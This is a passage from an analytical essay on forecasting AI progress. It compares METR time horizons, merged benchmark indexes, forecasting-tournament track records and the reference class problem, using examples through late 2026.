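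Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again, adding harder ones, so their 27 hours is on a different scale from the 207-day doubling time, and the 18-month forecast mixes the two. Joining scores from different task sets can be badly misleading. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours early in 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 in about nine months is one doubling every eight months. That would mean progress had slowed sharply, but Kinniment and colleagues find that it has sped up. The 12-hour figure was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

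Even with fixed tasks, one doubling of the time horizon may be easier than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

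GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025. Models crossed the easy stretch between those dates, which may explain some of the speed in the windows that start in 2023 or 2024. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon kept growing quickly above that stretch. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is one doubling every 113 days, although the estimate rests on two models.

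### A merged index

A forecaster who doesn't want to depend on one suite of tasks can combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

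1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The scale uses WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, as its reference point, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%. The two models would have looked similar on a single easy test, but the merged scale shows the gap between them.

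Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability (C) rose by 0.55 a year on their scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To give the scale a practical meaning, they fitted a formula that converts capability into a METR time horizon in minutes, e^(3.69C − 4.58). It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Formulas based on a single benchmark explained a median of 62%, and the one based on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software skills, predicted the horizons less accurately than using no benchmark at all.

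By this formula, a horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a capability of 3.74. At 0.55 a year, models would reach that level in August 2027, two years after GPT-5's release, and the interval for the rate gives dates from March 2027 to January 2028. The August date is very close to the September 2027 date from METR's latest report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts agreement between independent trends as a reason for more confidence, but these two are not independent, because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's horizons and both series follow largely the same models.

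With a merged index, a forecaster still has to choose which period to extrapolate from. When Ho and colleagues allowed the slope to change once, it rose from 0.35 a year to 0.69 in the spring of 2024. Extrapolating the slower rate would put month-long tasks in September 2028, and the faster one would put them in March 2027.

The index also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The forecaster's milestone may depend on just one of the skills the index averages.

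The published version of the index uses different units. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, and Epoch AI reported days later that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. If that rate continues, the best score will be 188 in November 2027. Predicting what a model with that score will be able to do is harder and requires a conversion like the one to time horizons.

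### How long benchmarks last

A new benchmark has no history to extend, but a forecaster can look at how long earlier benchmarks lasted. Ho and colleagues write that most of the recent ones saturate within one to two years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them.

ARC-AGI is a family of puzzle tests that people find easy and AI models find hard. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organizer, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

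AI scores rose faster on the third version, though how far depends on the test setup. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its interactive environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, but with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

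| ARC-AGI-3 score, November 2026 | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% |

The Claude score comes from another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A forecast that AI would solve ARC-AGI-3 within a year has come true on the adapted setup and is still unresolved on the standard one.

This class gives very different answers from a broader one. In May 2025, a forecaster who treated 95% on ARC-AGI-2 as an ambitious research goal and used Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 would have estimated about a 0.5% chance of success within eighteen months. A forecaster who used the record of earlier benchmarks would have thought success quite likely.

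The benchmark's own scores would have been little help, because scores near zero have almost no trend to extend. Ho and colleagues similarly note that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks that no model does well on yet. The class of all benchmarks is therefore most useful at launch, and a benchmark's own trend becomes useful once scores start to climb, though there is little progress left for either to predict near 100%.

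This class probably makes progress look faster than it is. Developers pay most attention to famous benchmarks, and nobody keeps reporting scores on forgotten ones. Kwa and colleagues add that the creators of some tests, including HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, removed questions that the best models of the time could answer. Scores on such a test start artificially low, and part of the later rise may come from new models failing on different questions.

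### Ceilings and selected tasks

METR's series has a ceiling too, set by its longest tasks. In March 2026, its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

METR's answer is to add longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did, but longer tasks require more human work. To confirm a 167-hour horizon, METR would need some tasks that take people more than a month of work. The 2,529 hours of human work behind the 2025 paper would cover only fifteen attempts at a month-long task. AI models could therefore reach the milestone on schedule without anyone being able to measure it well.

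Errors in the level of the curve have a fairly small effect on the date. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. If the 27-hour estimate were too high by that much, the milestone would come only about two months later at the 3.6-month doubling rate. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the date forward by one to two months. A bigger concern is that METR's stronger testers may have taken on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

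A second problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Laboratories also find such tasks the easiest to train models on, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts. Models could therefore improve faster on these tasks than on other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in the latest report that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

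The best reply is that harder conditions seem to shorten models' time horizons without slowing their growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their horizons grew at a similar rate. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. But programs scored all of these tasks, so these results don't measure how quickly models are improving at work that a program can't score.

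Forecasters select the benchmark series as well as the tasks. The AI Futures Project, in a remark quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The graph is appealing partly because its points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Out of dozens of benchmarks, a few will look smooth partly by luck, and people are most likely to extend those.

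### Trends that bend

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drives it will continue. Ho and colleagues tested this by extending their index's trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They suggest that slower growth in computing power could bend the trend down, and AI systems that help with AI research could bend it up.

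The upward bend may have begun. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

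A forecaster who halves the recent 3.6-month doubling time to account for this speed-up may be counting the same acceleration twice. Doubling the historical rate would already shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.5 months, almost exactly what Kinniment and colleagues measured.

A change in the doubling time can't move the date of a milestone this close very far. If the doubling time went back to seven months tomorrow, month-long tasks would arrive about nine months later than forecast. If it fell to 1.8 months, they would arrive about five months earlier. For a milestone ten doublings away, the same changes would delay the date by almost three years or bring it forward by a year and a half. Error bars estimated from other technologies, as in Farmer and Lafond's method, allow for ordinary variation in the rate but not for a lasting change in what drives it.

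A forecaster can also watch for a bend in the trend, but false alarms are common. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

### From a score to a milestone

A model can always fail on some tasks that are about as long as its 50% time horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would not help an employer whose work resembles the tasks it always failed.

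Many people would also want more than 50% reliability before saying that AI can do a month of software work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that models will succeed 80% of the time at a task two doublings after they succeed at it half the time. Two doublings took 14 months at the old rate and take about seven at the new one. The expert panels in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast this 80% horizon.

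METR times newcomers to a project, who work much more slowly than colleagues who know the code. On a set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI models' results matched the contractors' times. Work that takes a newcomer a month may therefore take an insider only a few days.

The largest gap comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) infers horizons at 80% success from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

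Each gap adds a fixed number of doublings to the forecast, as long as it stays the same size.

| Milestone requires | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4–6 | 2.0–2.6 | 7–9 months | 14–18 months |
| A month of an insider's work instead of a newcomer's | 5–18 | 2.3–4.2 | 8–15 months | 16–28 months |
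| Work inside AI companies instead of benchmark tasks | 33–41 | 5.0–5.4 | 18–19 months | 34–36 months |

The last two rows overlap, since the staff of an AI company are insiders. Suppose the milestone is a month of work (167 hours) inside OpenAI at 80% success. Dividing the starting 27 hours by five for reliability and by 33 for the setting leaves about ten minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes ten doublings instead of 2.6, which moves the date from September 2027 to November 2029 at the recent rate, and to the summer of 2032 at the older one.

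Naam's evidence also casts doubt on the assumption that the gaps stay the same size. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, METR's doubling time is the wrong rate for this milestone, and a forecaster would have to extend the companies' own figures instead. Those figures describe the work far more closely, but OpenAI's trend covers only four months.

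## How forecasts from broad and narrow classes have fared

Enough predictions about AI have now come due to compare some of these classes by their results. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had been accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts in AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons and similar subjects. They argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and made their last changes on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

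### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of those 38 asked about AI test results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
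| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But all four depended on better language models. If a single surprise produced them all, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the results favor the experts' view of AI by between 4 to 1 and 65 to 1, depending on how strongly the four outcomes were correlated.

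The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

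Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

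This result appears to favor narrow classes, since trend extrapolation uses the narrowest one, but it partly reflects the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who applied the no-change rule to the AI questions would have got all four wrong. There was also no trend to extend for an olympiad gold medal, which an AI system either wins or doesn't.

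### Whether broad base rates caused the misses

The superforecasters may have reasoned from how slowly technology usually advances, and AI may have been an exception. Their olympiad forecast fits this explanation. If we treat the gold medal as an ambitious research goal with one chance a year from 2023 to 2025, Davidson's formula gives a 1% chance of success by 2025 when the first-trial probability is 1/300, and 5.8% when it is 1/50. The superforecasters' 2.3% falls between these.

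The other forecasts don't fit. The superforecasters gave the benchmark results probabilities of 7% to 20%, higher than even the optimistic version of Davidson's class implies. A forecaster who expected all technology to advance slowly would have underestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, but the participants overestimated it.

Two explanations could account for both mistakes, and we can't tell from six results which is right. Forecasters may have expected every technology to improve at a middling pace, which would be too slow for some and too fast for others because technologies improve at very different rates, as Farmer and Lafond found. Or they may have believed the climate companies' plans and doubted the AI companies'.

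The teams' written reasons are better evidence of which classes people used. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects them for questions about the arrival of advanced AI and the growth of computing power, but not for the four questions that resolved. One team attributed its disagreement to how far back its members looked. Those with short timelines were projecting from the models of the previous year or two, while the others noted that "the concept of AI has been around for ~75 years" and that many optimistic predictions had failed.

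Teams also disagreed about which record of past predictions to learn from. Some pointed out that predictions about AI had usually been too optimistic, citing the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. Others pointed out that machine learning researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected. Both groups corrected for earlier forecasters' errors, but in opposite directions because they used different sets of forecasts.

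On computing power, some participants stopped extrapolating the trend because of an argument about causes. One team noted that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing as it had before 2018, a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the whole budget of the biggest companies. They were right to doubt that trend, since nobody spent close to that much. But the tournament's forecast for the most expensive run by 2024 was already wrong in 2023, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The forecast must have been too low, since a record can only go up, and an inside view contributed to the miss.

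The superforecasters also gave lower probabilities to grander milestones. They gave even odds that by 2060 a single AI system would pass four named tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an Atari game. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labor cheaply, and a 3.8% chance that world output would by then have grown more than 15% in one year. The last two milestones are harder, so some decline makes sense. The superforecasters may also have used a broader reference class when a milestone sounded more revolutionary. Their answers were not very consistent, since about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years but only 26% gave it even odds by 2070.

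Other forecasters made different errors on similar questions. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI, gave AI a 16% chance of succeeding at the olympiad by 2025, about twice the experts' figure. Christiano gave a 4% chance to the stronger claim that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. In 2025, AI systems won gold without solving the last problem, which is usually the hardest.

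Metaculus forecasters overestimated AI on the harder part of QuALITY, although the tournament's participants had underestimated it on the same test. The crowd's forecast for *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) was 80.6, and the result was 69.7. With only four AI questions, a different choice of test or scoring rule could have changed the conclusion on one of them.

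### One year ahead

Forecasts over a single year allow a cleaner comparison because most forecasters start from the same recent score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. The group was unusually bullish, as half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

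| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
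| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The largest overestimate and the largest underestimate of benchmark scores came from different kinds of reasoning. Some of the people who overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores used the class of all benchmarks, arguing that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Many people there reasoned about the test itself, thinking that it looked hard or that laboratories would not want to advertise models that were good at hacking, and few extrapolated from existing scores.

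The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast owes much to timing. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast of people who had already answered was lower, so AI had beaten their forecast for the end of 2025 by the end of 2024. People who answered later could start from o3's score, which improved the forecast more than any change of method did.

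The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and about half of that error came from a low starting point. The survey gave a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extended a trend of revenue doubling or tripling each year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

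Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made different errors from the median respondent. She found in her own review that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast, however, was $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She remarks that this reverses the usual complaint that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's practical usefulness. A respondent who extended trends for both could therefore have forecast benchmark scores too high and revenue too low.

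Cotra forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026. This almost matched the existing trend, since the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. The record reached 174 in November, so the top score rose about a third faster than she expected. Errors of this size are small compared with the gaps between forecasts from different reference classes.

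### Time horizons in 2026

Cotra got three different forecasts for the end of 2026 from METR's series, depending on which stretch she extrapolated. She started from a horizon of about five hours at the beginning of the year. The doubling time since 2019 gave about 16 hours, the one since 2024 gave 43, and the one for 2025 alone gave 54. Her own forecast in January was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

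In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's January forecast. We can't tell from that figure whether the January forecast was better than her later guess of 100 hours, because METR had switched to harder tasks before November and her later guess was about tasks like the old ones. This is a weakness of narrow classes. If the people who maintain a series have to change the measure to keep up with progress, even a precise forecast may never get a clear result.

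The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the harder standard of 80% success in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey it has run since 2025. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 3.5 hours by the end of December would require a doubling time of about seven months, almost exactly what Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a forecast of about 7.5 hours.

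The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and just below the other two forecasts. METR's later figure of 27 hours at 50% success suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, if the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds. On that estimate, the forecast from the long window was too slow.

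The panel's longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos figure, so a model would reach it in February 2027 at the old seven-month rate. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would take at least two and a half years to double after 2026. The panelists seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply, although medians for separate questions don't have to describe any one person's view.

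### Millennium Prize problems

The clearest test of a broad class came from pure mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the remaining six or substantially assist in solving it. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

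Forecasters who gave low numbers often cited the record of one solution in 25 years. Those who gave high numbers mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI had made them irrelevant. In Reynolds's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland objected to starting the count in 2000. The problems had been open for about a century on average, so he thought the record was worse than it looked.

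For each of these classes, the table gives the implied chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve at least one of the six remaining problems between September 2025 and the end of 2030.

| Reference class | Rate | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The prize problems since 2000 | One solution in 25 years | 19% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 per problem per year | 17% |
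| The prize problems since mathematicians first posed them | About 1 in 700 per problem per year | 4% |

The panel's median was about the same as the highest of these, though the panelists were forecasting a solution that needed AI. A small crowd on Metaculus was more optimistic, even about a harder event. Before the events of 2026, it gave a 26.5% chance that an AI would solve a prize problem on its own and publish the proof in a peer-reviewed journal before 2030 (Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024). Its median date was December 2035.

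AI solved the first one less than a year after LEAP's survey closed. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed the same month.

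The panel's 2027 forecast will still score well. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute's rules require two years to pass after publication, so any 2026 proof could be recognized in late 2028 at the earliest. Mayland noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. The institute took more than seven years to recognize the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would make even the 2030 question resolve "no". Forecasters who read the rules closely will get credit for knowing the institute's procedures, and that credit won't measure how well they understood AI.

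Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. He said the biggest influence on his number was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. A different company produced one 20 months after that statement. This inside view beat every base rate in the table. But the president of the Clay Institute, who also knew the problems well, had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious, so anyone who wanted to rely on insiders had to choose between the two.

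Two successes in one year are hard to reconcile with the record of conjectures, though a single success after a forecast of 20% would have proved little. At 1 in 170 per problem per year, the chance that mathematicians would settle two or more of the six in a given year is about 1 in 2,000. The list dates from 2000, so nobody could have picked the problems to match the results. In October, OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation that is not on the list (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In January, Cotra had listed writing a publishable paper for a leading mathematics or theory journal among five things that AI probably would not do by the end of the year.

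Forecasts for the remaining problems on the list, such as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, depend on how much weight the forecaster gives to 2026. At the old rate, P versus NP has a 2% chance of being settled by the end of 2030. Treating the old rate as one virtual success in 170 problem-years and adding the two successes in six problem-years from 2026 raises the chance to about 7%. Using the 2026 rate alone raises it to 80%.

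Experts disagree roughly as widely. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote in a blog post on November 25, 2026 that he felt a proof "is not far". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), his colleague Lance Fortnow held to his prediction that he would not live to see one.

### Which breadth did better, and how far ahead

When a quantity had a measured history, forecasters who extended that history by a year usually came closest, and they did better when they started from the latest figure. On benchmarks, their forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In 2026, forecasts based on longer stretches of METR's series were too low because progress had sped up.

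For unprecedented events, such as an olympiad gold or the solution of a prize problem, the broad classes gave chances that were much too low. Narrow classes didn't give a usable number either. The LEAP forecasters who cited AI's olympiad medals and rising benchmark scores were right about the direction, but they had no record of how often such scores had led to solutions of famous problems. AI progress was also unusually fast throughout these years, which favors anyone who expected a lot. Stalled progress would make the broad classes look better, as it did for hydrogen and carbon capture in the 2022 tournament.

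None of these results covers more than about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks over the rest of the century, so a good short-term record helps little in choosing between long-term forecasts.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, although only five of the experts answered. Davidson's rule, applied from the end of 2022, gives a 2% chance of AGI by 2030 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 6.5% chance with 1/50. The 2030 result will be the first eight-year test of a broad class on AGI, the milestone Davidson built his framework to forecast.

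## Whether choosing a class is an inside view in disguise

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who wanted to learn from past predictions about AI looked at different predictions and corrected their own in opposite directions. If people choose a reference class according to what they already believe about AI, the class may only repeat those beliefs. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, writes as a superforecaster that when the choice is subjective, forecasting starts to look like "inside-views all the way down". The full argument has five steps:

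1. A forecast depends on the reference class.
2. The data do not pick the class.
3. So the forecaster picks it, by judging which features of the case matter.
4. That judgment depends on ideas about how the thing being forecast works, so it is an inside view.
5. So the outside view has no authority of its own.

The first three steps restate what Hájek calls the epistemological problem. The last two would make the outside view useless for checking any theory of AI.

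### When the data can pick the class

Some forecasts depend more on the choice of class than others. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that an insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% with a different set of past drivers, which is good enough for insurance. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives figures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class, for the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. For AGI taking control of the resources that people now control, its figures range only from 5% to 60%. Any figure in that narrower range supports taking the possibility seriously, so that conclusion doesn't depend on choosing the right class.

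Data can also help choose between classes. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, points out that an outside view of how long projects take is much like a statistical regression. Someone records the size, budget, incentives and planned duration of many projects, and the data determine how much weight each feature gets. Among the 200 chemical plants, for example, forecasting olefin plants separately reduces the average squared error only about a fifth as much as forecasting plants with a new technology separately. A manager who knew no chemistry could therefore tell that novelty was the more useful feature.

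Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that making many predictions helps reduce the reference class problem, although statistics alone can't solve it for a single individual. But there are no past AGIs to sort into reference classes. Track records don't help much with very rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster scores higher.

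So the second step of the argument is false for chemical plants and roughly true for AGI. It is partly true for next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI could test several curves on METR's series, but someone still had to decide that the series was worth extending.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls a dispute "reference class tennis" when each side answers the other's class with one of its own. His main example is self-improving AI, meaning AI that redesigns itself and so gets better at redesigning itself. The classes below come from his *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

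| Proposed by | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a LessWrong user | Beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which (according to taw) came true | It won't happen |
| Robin Hanson | Sudden speed-ups in growth, after animal brains, humans, farming and industry appeared | The economy will double every week to month |
| Ray Kurzweil | Moore's law | Computers will keep improving at the old pace, even once they far outthink people |
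| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the beginning of human design | Forecasts based on past trends will be far too cautious |

Yudkowsky offered his own reference class only to illustrate how people argue from reference classes. He objects that we can't say which class AI resembles until we have seen what it does. He prefers to reason about causes, even if that gives only weak and vague predictions.

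Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. He compares forecasting from such a record to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. There are many past cases with similar causes, and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other.

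Hanson's class does better on that last condition than one might expect, because animal brains and farming are hardly alike either. But a class with such varied members can't support a precise forecast. According to Hanson, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each new era grew between 57 and 267 times as fast as the one before. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and fourteen weeks. This forecast only partly overlaps with Hanson's own estimate of a week to a month, and it relies on three ratios, one of which compares brain size with population.

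In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson defended comparing self-improving AI with farming and industry. He argued that two things can be alike for one purpose and unlike for another. To calculate how hard a hammer hits, for example, we need its length, head mass and recoil, but to decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, we need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Hanson thinks the relevant feature of self-improving AI is a sudden speed-up in growth, and economists have spent decades testing ideas about what causes such speed-ups. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that grouping AI with farming and industry comes close to assuming the conclusion, and that deciding what belongs in the group already requires causal reasoning.

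Armstrong thinks the growth transitions are probably not a single phenomenon, because each has its own local explanation. He asks whether newly discovered documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural one. A commenter replied that a large enough discovery might, and that changes in how innovations spread could have caused several of the transitions. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz doubted that so few transitions could form a series, and Ege Erdil answered that nobody can assume present growth will continue either. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson conceded that his theory was less accurate and testable than one in physics.

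Yudkowsky's other objection is that even a trend with plenty of data can change when the conditions behind it change. The economist Robert Lucas noticed that the relation between inflation and unemployment came from a period when the Federal Reserve was holding inflation down. When the Federal Reserve stopped, the relation shifted. Moore's law likewise describes progress made by human engineers. Suppose the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. If the first doubling in chip speed took 18 months, the next would take 9 and the one after that 4.5, so all the doublings would fit within 36 months.

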